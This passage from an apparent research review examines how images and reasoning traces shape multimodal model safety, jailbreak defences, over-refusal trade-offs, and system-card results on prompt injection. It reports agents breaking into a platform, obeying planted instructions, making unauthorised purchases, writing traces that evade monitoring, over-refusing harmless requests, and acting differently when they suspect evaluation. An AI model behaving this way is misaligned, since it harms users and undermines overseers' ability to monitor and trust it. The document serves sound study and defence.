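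The low scores at layer 32 are therefore not very surprising, since the image has little effect there even when nothing is wrong. Layer 21 is more interesting because the model still needs the image at about that depth. The relevant comparison is between harmful and harmless text at the same layer. Dong and colleagues make this comparison for LLaVA-CoT, but the scores for Qwen3-VL-Thinking are reported without it.

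Even a clear difference in attention would not show that attention causes refusals. The refusal may already be determined, and the model may keep attending to the dangerous object because it is about to mention it. To test for causation, researchers could block the model's access to the dangerous region in the deep layers when the text is harmful, and see whether refusals disappear. Dong and colleagues' defence, which puts the danger into words before the model answers, can help even if attention does not cause refusals.

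Still, the diagnosis describes a real pattern, in which a model identifies a risk and proceeds anyway. It also fits rationalisation in text-only models, which have no visual attention to collapse.

### Reasoning that drifts away from the image

Several groups have measured how a model's use of an image changes during a reasoning trace. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested QVQ-72B-Preview on mathematics problems that it couldn't solve without the image. They stopped the model partway, removed the image, and had it continue from its own written reasoning. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

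Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens. They then removed the image at fixed points while the model was answering. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-32B on three of their test sets:

| Image removed after | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | HallusionBench (illusions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.3% | 51.6% | 75.7% |
| 50 tokens | 67.6% | 27.9% | 74.2% |
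| 100 tokens | 70.3% | 35.5% | 75.5% |
| 200 tokens | 73.6% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| 300 tokens | 73.9% | 47.5% | 75.6% |

The image matters most early in the reasoning, but how long it matters depends on the task. On the logic problems, the model still lost 4 points when the image was removed after 300 tokens. The HallusionBench figures for later removals are not very informative, because many answers were probably finished before the image was removed.

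Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the visual tokens but kept the model's stored internal vectors for the words it had already written, and those vectors can contain information about the image that the words don't. Sun and colleagues cleared the stored vectors and gave the model only the text it had written, so their result is better evidence that written words can replace the image.

Drift away from the image also causes mistakes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of Vision-R1, an open reasoning model, and found that 55% were errors of perception and 33% errors of logic. They then interrupted the model at various points and asked for an immediate answer. For many of the perception errors, the model gave the right answer at an earlier point but a wrong one at the end. This slightly overstates the effect, because a model with many chances to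 answer will sometimes guess correctly. But showing the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, which suggests that part of the problem was that the model had been relying too little on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that lengthening a trace moved attention away from the image and towards the instructions, and *Remember-R1* still reported the problem in August 2026.

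Because of drift, an image loses direct influence over a long trace, but it can still steer the reasoning through what the model wrote about it early on, which stays in the text and which later steps rely on. If the kitchen robot writes in its second sentence that the bowl is microwave safe, covering the sticker afterwards will change very little. The same is true of a wrong description produced by a cue that the trace never mentions.

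Drift can also protect the model. If its reasoning mentions early that the bowl is metal, that observation persists too, and a reassuring sticker is less likely to override it later. Drift does the most harm when the first few sentences omit a hazard, because the model becomes less and less likely to check the image again. This could produce much of what Dong and colleagues describe without the model actively suppressing the danger.

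Applying these findings to harmful requests is an extrapolation. The drift experiments used mathematics, logic and perception questions, where the useful content of a picture is easy to put into words. None of the studies included harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model's refusal or compliance depends on the image in the same way.

### Experiments that move the trace or change the activations

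The best evidence on transmission would come from giving a model a trace written for a different image. Zaman and Srivastava moved traces between text-only questions, and *Beyond What They Say* replaced traces written for misleading pictures with ones written for clean pictures. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did something similar with a vision-based robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The experimenters changed which object the reasoning named but left the operator's instruction alone. They also gave the robot a wrong instruction with the reasoning it would have written for the right one. Of the seven ways they corrupted the reasoning, naming the wrong object did the most damage.

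Other studies have intervened on activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) does this in a text-only model while keeping, regenerating or removing the reasoning trace, and reports that the trace disrupts simple attempts to steer refusal. For requests with images, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) strengthens refusals using directions learned from text alone, and *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts the activations it identifies as unsafe.

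| Experiment | Images | Harmful requests | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Srivastava | No | No | Trace |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | No | Yes | Trace and activations |
| *Beyond What They Say* | Yes | No | Trace |
| *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* | Yes | No | Trace |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Activations |

No row combines images, harmful requests and a trace moved from one prompt to another. The missing experiment would use requests like those in FigStep and swap traces between a harmful picture and a matched harmless one. It would also record the model's internal state at the first token of the trace for each picture. If the two states already predicted different outcomes, the experimenters could copy the state from one run into the other and see whether the trace changed. The closest existing experiments add safety text early in the trace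 or describe the danger in words. They can show that a better trace makes an answer safer, but not that a harmful image caused a harmful answer by changing the trace.

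## What happens when the image reading or the reasoning is corrected

When a defence removes harm by correcting one step in a model's processing, it shows that the step can affect the outcome, but an error there may not have caused the harm. Reminding the kitchen robot that the bowl is metal may stop it from pressing start, but a sign telling it never to use the microwave would also stop it, even if the bowl were ceramic. So to interpret a successful defence, we need to know what else the correction added and how the model now treats harmless requests.

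### Separating the picture from the request

Dong and colleagues built a defence against what they call Safety Context Amnesia, in which harmless text leads a model to understate a danger it has detected. The defence has two steps and does not change the protected model's weights.

In the first step, a separate small model examines the picture. It uses the user's text to decide where to look, but doesn't follow the text as an instruction. It then writes two short descriptions and lists the visual details that support each. One describes the harmless purpose that the picture and request suggest, and the other describes any danger. Dong and colleagues trained this model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, on 3,881 examples that GPT-4o had labelled.

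In the second step, the protected model restates both descriptions and considers whether it can do what the user wants while avoiding the danger. If it can't, it refuses and gives the danger as its reason. Otherwise it answers as usual.

The table shows the share of safe responses on VLSBench, where the danger is in the picture and the text looks harmless. The middle column is for AdaShield, an older defence that tells the model to check the picture for anything harmful before following an instruction.

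| Model | No defence | Told to check the picture | Two-step defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 55.33% | 69.33% | 80.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking (reasoning) | 29.34% | 54.66% | 77.33% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 16.89% | 27.34% | 66.67% |
| LLaVA-CoT (reasoning) | 17.34% | 30.67% | 65.34% |
| InternVL2.5 | 16.00% | 59.33% | 63.33% |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 12.67% | 40.52% | 57.33% |

The two-step defence helped every model, but it helped Llama 3.2 Vision and InternVL2.5 slightly more than the reasoning models built from them. In those pairs, it is therefore not repairing a fault that reasoning training introduced. The reasoning model gained much more than its base model only in the Qwen pair. The simple instruction to check the picture achieved between a fifth (Llama 3.2 Vision) and nine tenths (InternVL2.5) of the full gain, so a good part of the improvement may come from prompting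 the model to think about safety at all.

Models may fail to see the danger, or they may see it and fail to act on it. Dong and colleagues replaced the specially trained describer with an ordinary prompt. On VLSBench's self-harm requests, LLaVA-CoT's safe responses rose from 30.4% to 75.2% with the prompt and to 92.1% with the trained describer. The prompt achieved about three quarters of the trained describer's gain, which suggests that existing models could already see most of the dangers. In another test, supplying the visual evidence without the conflict check helped only a little.

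*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It adds a "safety awareness" direction to models' activations when the text is harmless but the picture is harmful. The models' representation of what the request means is already close to that of openly harmful requests and barely changes, but their leaning towards refusal rises sharply. Attention to the harmful parts of the picture also rises, though that could be a side effect. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) intervenes on attention directly and finds that directing it to the relevant part of a picture makes reasoning more accurate. But it uses ordinary visual questions, so it can't show that attention controls refusals.

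Dong and colleagues' experiment lacks a control that keeps the conflict check but supplies a description that omits the danger. If the models still refused under that control, the wording of the check would explain the result better than the corrected reading of the picture.

The defence also did badly in one test, an attack aimed at the reasoning process. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored worse with the defence than without it in four of six categories of harm. On illegal activity, the share of its responses judged safe fell from 86.9% to 42.3%. Dong and colleagues blame the judge model, because they reread 100 responses counted as failures and found an explicit refusal in 87. However, they reread only responses written with the defence on, so the judge's error rate without it is unknown. Their explanation is that reasoning models write unusually elaborate refusals. This fits InternVL2.5 less well,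 because it has no reasoning training and also scored worse with the defence in three categories.

### Correcting the first few steps

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) corrected the reasoning trace while the model was writing it. After each step, a guard model scored the trace so far for safety. If the score fell below a threshold, the system discarded the step and had the model write it again after the words "Wait, think safely".

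The tests covered six open reasoning models, including R1-Onevision, LLaVA-CoT and LlamaV-o1, and used four sets of jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content, in either the reasoning trace or the answer. R1-Onevision's attack success rate on HADES fell from 69.07% to 5.65%, and Vision-R1's on MM-SafetyBench fell from 59.64% to 2.84%.

For three of the models, Ghosal and colleagues also limited how far into the trace the system could intervene. Most of the improvement came from corrections in the first one to three steps, and allowing later ones added little. They conclude that early steps determine how the rest of the reasoning goes. That fits the earlier finding that text-only models settle on an outcome early, but the experiment didn't test late corrections on their own. Every version that allowed corrections allowed one at the first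 step, and the inserted words stayed in the context for the rest of the response. Inserting the same words at the fifth step might have worked equally well.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Neutral phrases such as "Wait, think again" didn't make the next step safe, so the interruption alone isn't enough.
- Drawing up to 20 alternative next steps and keeping the safest one didn't reach the threshold either. With the safety phrase, two samples were enough.
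- A different guard model gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on one classifier.

They also compared the method with shortening the reasoning or starting it with a fixed safety sentence. These are averages across models, with accuracy measured on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems:

| Condition | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 44.01% | 63.51% |
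| No reasoning | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Minimal reasoning | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| Correction of unsafe steps | 5.30% | 63.46% |

The second row bears directly on transmission. Without a trace, attacks still succeeded 31% of the time, only about 13 points below the original 44%. Even that drop may overstate the trace's influence on answers, since an absent trace can't be counted as harmful. Correcting the trace lowered the success rate by 39 points. Most of that improvement is hard to explain as undoing damage done by the reasoning, because most of the harm occurred without any reasoning. The safety phrase seems to work at least partly as a new instruction. This comparison is rough, since forcing a reasoning model to skip its trace may disrupt it in other ways.

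The method also made attacks that relied mainly on text less successful, so its benefit isn't specific to images. Accuracy on mathematics held up, but mathematics problems don't test whether the model now refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Training on safety-minded traces

A developer can also teach a model to write safer traces in the first place. Lou and colleagues took pictures and requests from two safety datasets and had a large vision-language model describe each picture. They gave each description and its request, along with safety guidelines, to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, which wrote a trace and an answer. Another model and human reviewers filtered out poor examples. Lou and colleagues then trained R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT to imitate the remaining examples.

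As a control, the same models were trained on the answers alone, without the traces. SIUO measures how well a model recognizes hazards, so a higher score is better.

| Model and training | FigStep attack success | MM-SafetyBench attack success | SIUO safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, untreated | 72.20% | 79.57% | 17.31% |
| Trained on traces and answers | 15.80% | 21.79% | 71.26% |
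| Trained on answers only | 20.80% | 16.37% | 63.47% |
| LLaVA-CoT, untreated | 84.80% | 72.26% | 26.95% |
| Trained on traces and answers | 12.20% | 8.87% | 74.85% |
| Trained on answers only | 28.60% | 6.67% | 67.66% |

Training on answers alone produced 91% of the improvement on FigStep for R1-Onevision and 77% for LLaVA-CoT. On MM-SafetyBench, it worked better than training on traces and answers together. Safe traces helped more with recognising hazards, where a model has to work out what is wrong with a scene. The models trained only on answers also tended to drop their reasoning and refuse in one line, which is a loss for users who want an explanation.

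Nearly all of the improvement came from the models giving unsafe answers less often after a safe trace. Based on the rates measured before training, if every trace had been safe and nothing else had changed, unsafe answers on FigStep would have fallen only to 68.4% for R1-Onevision and 77.4% for LLaVA-CoT. Training made 97.2% of R1-Onevision's traces and 93.2% of LLaVA-CoT's safe, and lowered their unsafe answers to 15.8% and 12.2%.

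The traces may still have mattered, because a "safe" trace from an untrained model may already contain a plan to comply, while one from a trained model may contain a warning about the danger and a decision to refuse. But a trace without harmful content offers little assurance that the answer will be safe. After training, 99% of R1-Onevision's remaining unsafe answers followed a safe trace, as did 97% of LLaVA-CoT's.

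### Guiding the decision as well as the reasoning

Yousaf and colleagues argue that a model trained on another model's traces copies its faults along with its judgement. This kind of training amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z, y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z, y \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here q is the distribution of the teacher's traces z and answers y for an input x, p_θ is the distribution of the model being trained, and D_KL measures how far p_θ is from q. This objective trains the model to imitate the teacher's overcautious refusals just as much as its sensible ones.

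Yousaf and colleagues instead have the model write its own training examples. For harmful requests, it first writes a reasoning trace after a short safety notice, then revises the trace to explain why the request is harmful and should be declined, and finally writes a refusal based on the revised trace. For harmless requests, they use the model's ordinary responses, written without guidance. They then train the model on these examples.

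They built up the guidance on LLaVA-CoT one part at a time:

| Guidance used to write the training examples | Attack success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| Safety notice | 40.5% |
| Safety notice and guided reasoning | 29.9% |
| Safety notice, guided reasoning and guided decision | 1.7% |

Guiding the reasoning helped, but attacks still succeeded nearly a third of the time until the decision was guided separately. Because the answer also depends directly on the image and the request, a model can write that a request is harmful and still comply. In tests without any training, Yousaf and colleagues also found that giving the model a safe reference answer made its final response safer, even though its reasoning could stay unsafe.

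Both results are evidence for a direct route from the input to the answer, but they don't measure how large its effect is. The model in the third row learned from examples in which nothing ensured that a safe answer followed the corrected trace, so some of its failures may be imitations of those examples. The guided decision supplies the opening words of a refusal, and a model trained on refusals will refuse more.

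How the guidance is given to the model also matters. When Yousaf and colleagues put both kinds of guidance into a single request, FigStep attacks succeeded 61.5% of the time after training, compared with 2.0% when the guidance was given in three stages. Single requests that guided only the reasoning gave 44.0%, and those that guided only the conclusion gave 29.1%. Combining the two in one request therefore did worse than using either alone, which suggests that their effects are not independent. Removing about 640 of the 4,055 training examples raised the three-stage figure from 2.0% to 9.6%, so small differences between methods should be treated with caution.

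### The cost in refused harmless requests

Yousaf and colleagues retrained LLaVA-CoT on Lou and colleagues' traces, using the same training inputs as for their own method, so the two methods are directly comparable. Average over-refusal combines two test sets, and the last column shows the results for one of them, MossBench.

| Training | Attack success | Average over-refusal | Over-refusal, MossBench |
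|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 16.3% |
| Short safe answers (VLGuard) | 0.5% | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Teacher's traces (Lou and colleagues) | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.3% |
| Self-guided traces | 1.7% | 55.9% | 54.3% |

Self-guided traces are clearly better than the teacher's on this model, but over-refusal is still far above its original level. On R1-Onevision, they lowered over-refusal from 69.5% to 58.7%, but slightly more attacks got through, 2.6% instead of 1.3%. The advantage is also smaller on MossBench than on the other test set, MMSafetyAware. MMSafetyAware asks the model whether a sentence is safe given the picture, which is not quite the same as helping with a harmless request.

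In one example, a picture of a basketball game is paired with the sentence "Shoot!!". The model trained on the teacher's traces identified basketball as the likely context, but still treated the word as ambiguous and refused. The self-guided model recognised the expression as part of the game. However, when the picture contained something that discourages the harm, such as a prohibition sign, the self-guided model refused 71.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 62.0% for the teacher-trained model.

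*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation based on text models. Harmful training requests also contain harmless words, and a model that learns to refuse the requests learns to refuse in response to those words too. A knife or a warning sign in a picture could become a trigger in the same way. If so, some of the drop in attack success comes from the model reacting to surface cues, and that part of the drop is weak evidence that its reasoning has been corrected.

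Text-only reasoning models face the same trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training models to decide whether a request is safe to answer before they start reasoning. The trained models refused most harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with a competing method, though over-refusal was still noticeable in some settings.

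### Checking the answer

An output classifier blocks responses that look harmful, whatever form the request took. It does not examine how the model arrived at a response, so its success is not evidence of where the harm came from.

*SafeSteer* (2026) includes a comparison with MLLM-Protector, a detector for harmful responses. On Qwen2.5-VL, the detector cut attack success on FigStep from 35.2% to 14.6%, but the model's score on a general test of visual ability fell from 57.5% to 39.0%. On the newer Qwen3-VL, the detector made little difference to attack success on FigStep, which was already only 12.6%.

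Dong and colleagues found that the same detector barely helped on VLSBench. The share of safe responses rose from 17.3% to 22.1% for LLaVA-CoT and fell slightly for Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The danger in these requests depends on the scene, as in the example of the robot closing a door on a cat.

Giving the classifier the image should help if the classifier uses it well. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a classifier that reads the request, response and image together and gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. It judged responses better than a somewhat larger guard model that reasons first, and took about 1/150 of the time. The reasoning guard was still better at judging requests and at handling cases where the image was the only input. Na found that the reasoning guard gave almost no attention to the image when it reached its verdict, and suspects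 that both guards are limited by their image encoders, a problem that more reasoning would not fix.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the results above come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can change approach when a defence blocks the first attempt. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their method against attackers who do this. Their method was also weaker on BeaverTails-V, a fixed test set outside their main benchmarks, where 30.0% of responses were still harmful.

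*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on text-only models. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, its defence reduced successful attacks from 33 to 11 when the prompts were fixed. Against an attacker with ten attempts who could adapt to the replies, it reduced them only from 72 to 48. An attacker who never saw the replies did nearly as well, with 70 successes without the defence and 41 with it, so repeated tries seem to explain more of the increase than adaptation does. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which adjusts text models' activations, also warns that near-zero attack success on fixed tests doesn't mean a defence is robust.

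Defences for multimodal models have produced mixed results:

- In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), image attacks on a defended Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 25.6% of the time at first. When the attacker also targeted the harm detector and could alter the image more, success rose to 46.8%.
- *MMAligner* (2026) held up better. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence got coherent harmful answers at most 5% of the time by altering the image, and at most 30% by altering the model's activations directly. The search for a better image lasted only ten steps, so a more patient attacker might do better.
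- The detector in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) forced attackers to trade stealth against harm. But they optimised a stand-in for the detector's score and not the score itself, which makes the test easier to pass.
- *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concerns models that an attacker has tampered with so that their reasoning changes course on a signal. A monitor still caught most of the hijacked traces under each of five adaptive attacks.

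Outside attackers want an agent to act on a false belief about what it sees, and *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) has the most relevant test of a defense against them. Its agents may act on a claim about an image only if separately checked evidence supports it. In a simulation of 200 tasks, an attacker who saw each rejection and could retry up to five times got unsafe actions through 0% of the time, compared with 47.3% for an agent without the check. The agents with the check also completed all the harmless tasks. A kitchen robot built this way would need evidence about the bowl other than its sticker, and the protection would be only as good as that evidence.

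## What developers and testers report about deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models in laboratories. A deployed product also has instructions, filters and monitoring around the model, and attackers can reach it through web pages, emails and attachments. Developers describe some of their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's 2026 cards include results for harmful requests with images and for instructions planted by outsiders, but those results don't separate the effect of an image from the effect of the same content in words.

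### Harmful requests with pictures

OpenAI introduced its image test in July 2025 alongside ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the agent carries out tasks through a remote visual browser. The test combines text and images into requests for content that OpenAI prohibits, and measures how often the model avoids an unsafe response. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship model of that release. The last column comes from a separate, general test that uses difficult conversations modelled on real use.

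| Category | GPT-5.4, images | GPT-5.5, images | GPT-5.6 Sol, images | GPT-5.6 Sol, general test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Erotic or sexual content | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 94.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the image test than on the general test in all four categories. OpenAI built the general test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so this doesn't mean that pictures made the model safer. The card's vision results don't include a matched text control.

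The table also shows unsafe answers about extremism rising from 0.5% for GPT-5.4 to 1.4% for GPT-5.5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the minor regressions as not statistically significant, but doesn't give the number of test items beside the scores. The rise from 1.4% to 2.5% would need about 1,200 independent items per model to be statistically significant, while the rise from 0.5% to 2.5% would need only about 280.

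OpenAI repeated the image test on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small drop in the hate category was not significant.

Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker. The Astra card also includes a test using prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3% of those in the most severe biology category and 48.3% of those about severe violence, while Astra resisted about 98% of both. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are not surprising, since the prompts were designed to beat models like it. But they show that a model can handle ordinary prohibited requests well and still fail badly under attack. OpenAI's image test seems to measure how well a model handles ordinary prohibited requests much more than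 how well it resists attacks.

Improvements can also reverse. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. According to a commentary on that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

None of these image results can show whether reasoning amplifies an image's effect. The test scores only the model's output, so a harmful reasoning trace followed by a safe answer would not count against the model. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all of its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use the model that way, and tested capabilities at the highest setting. Running safety tests at the lowest settings is a reasonable way to estimate risk in ordinary use, but measuring amplification requires testing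 the same images at both the lowest and highest settings, along with a harmless image at each.

### From the model to the product

A model's safety score may not reflect the safety of the product built on it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic found that the system prompt similarly helped Claude Opus 5, compared with using the model through the programming interface without one. OpenAI runs its general safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the scores may understate its products' safety.

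Tests by different groups are also hard to compare. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% on standard text tests. OpenAI's own image scores for that model range from 98.6% to 99.8%. The prompts and scoring differ, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is safer with images.

The best way to find out how often a product gives harmful answers is to study real conversations. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically. From these results, OpenAI predicted that the rate of prohibited sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07%. However, it left out conversations that included images or other media, so the forecast does not cover harm from image input.

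### Instructions planted by outsiders

An outside attacker has to place instructions where an agent will read them. OpenAI's models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. In a test with instructions planted in search results and other tool outputs, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models do too well on it.

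Its replacement uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI reports that attacks on Astra succeeded in 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77%. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist planted instructions, so the model may do better against GPT-Red than against an attacker with different methods.

An outside benchmark fits that suspicion. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, Astra's rate for a single attempt is:

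$$1 - (1 - 0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.6\%$$

If some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others, the single-attempt rate is higher, possibly as high as 8.5%. Even a rate of 0.6% could matter if thousands of agents visit an attacker's web page. However, Gray Swan picked these attacks for the benchmark, so an average attacker would probably do worse.

An agent that operates a computer may read a page as text, look at a screenshot of it, or do both, and the published rates don't distinguish between these cases. The rates show that planted instructions still sometimes work on a leading model, but not whether the model is more vulnerable to them in screenshots than in text. The altered pictures in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* are more direct evidence that images can mislead deployed models.

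OpenAI ran more detailed tests on dots, the agents it launched in September. They are powered by Astra and run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. In one test, dots received 50,000 simulated emails over 100 runs, including 16,600 attacks written by GPT-Red, none of which succeeded. In another, GPT-Red kept rewriting an email in response to what the agent did, and all 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate series, failed.

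When an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. For 2,638 attempts, this gives 0.11%. But attempts within a series are versions of the same email and may all fail for the same reason. If each series counts as a single attempt, the upper limit is 3%.

Human testers then tried to hijack dots or extract private data, often by impersonating co-workers or online services. OpenAI reports that dots resisted attacks through attachments and hidden instructions, but testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities. The card's summary doesn't give the number of attachments that were images, so this is only weak evidence about resistance to attacks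 through images.

### What an incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident led OpenAI to study how agents find and influence each other. In one test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

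OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often such behaviour happens in normal use. The test does show that an agent can pick up a harmful goal from material its user never mentioned. Neither the break-in nor the message-board test provides evidence that a picture was responsible.

Agents can also misbehave when nobody has planted anything. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The table shows the share of tests that ended in an unauthorised transaction, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user first.

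| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

If an agent buys the wrong item after viewing a page with a suspicious picture, the picture may not be the cause. The policy also shows how a developer can limit the damage without knowing the cause, since asking the user to confirm can stop a bad purchase whether the agent misread a picture, obeyed a hidden instruction or misunderstood the user.

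To find the cause, an investigator would need the page as the agent saw it and many repeated runs of the task. Suppose a banner on a shopping page contains an instruction to send the order to a different address. The investigator could run the task with the original banner, with the instruction removed from the banner, and with the instruction typed elsewhere on the page instead. If the agent obeys the typed instruction as often as the one in the banner, the image only delivered the text. If it obeys the one in the banner more often, putting the instruction in an image made the attack stronger.

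Investigators need a different comparison when the image contains no words. If an agent buys the wrong item after seeing an altered product photo, the investigator would replace the photo with the unaltered version. A clear drop in wrong purchases would show that the alteration affected the agent's behaviour, but not whether it did so through the agent's reasoning or by affecting the decision directly.

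### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

Answering that last question requires access to the reasoning trace. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's traces and the policies behind its safeguards, which outside users can't see. OpenAI says this access made jailbreaks easier to find. An outside researcher can still change the image and measure the total effect on the answer. But without the full trace, they can't run the trace swaps needed to measure transmission.

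Even developers can't rely on a reasoning trace to show how a model reached its answer. OpenAI told its models how to write their traces, for example in alternating upper- and lower-case letters, and measured how often they complied. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, OpenAI asked which official was known by a certain nickname and told the models not to reason about the question. In its trace, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

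This ability seems to have limits. OpenAI also asked the models to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could do so without a monitor noticing. A hard calculation needs much more written reasoning than recalling a name. Reading a short instruction in a screenshot or misidentifying an object probably needs little, so an image could plausibly affect an answer without leaving much sign in the trace. This is an inference from text experiments in which the models were following instructions about their traces. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its traces better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, which makes this limitation of monitoring more important.

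### Why the public record can mislead in both directions

Successful attacks may go unnoticed, especially when an agent leaks data without disrupting the user's task. Companies and victims may also keep the attacks they discover private. Both make the public record understate the danger. But researchers have more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones, so a collection of published attacks can make products look easier to attack than they are. Neither record includes the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

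Tests chosen by developers have their own biases. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that its models handle badly, which lowers their scores. Training a model against the same automated attacker used in the test raises its score. Fixing a weakness and then retesting mainly the scenarios where testers found it can also inflate scores, because a new attack may work where the old one no longer does.

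A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reran real internal coding tasks in simulation and checked the traces for signs that the model suspected an evaluation. It found them in 8.83% of Astra's runs and 4.76% of the smaller GPT-6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where any model showed these signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same reduction as with all tasks included. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model could recognise a test without writing that down.
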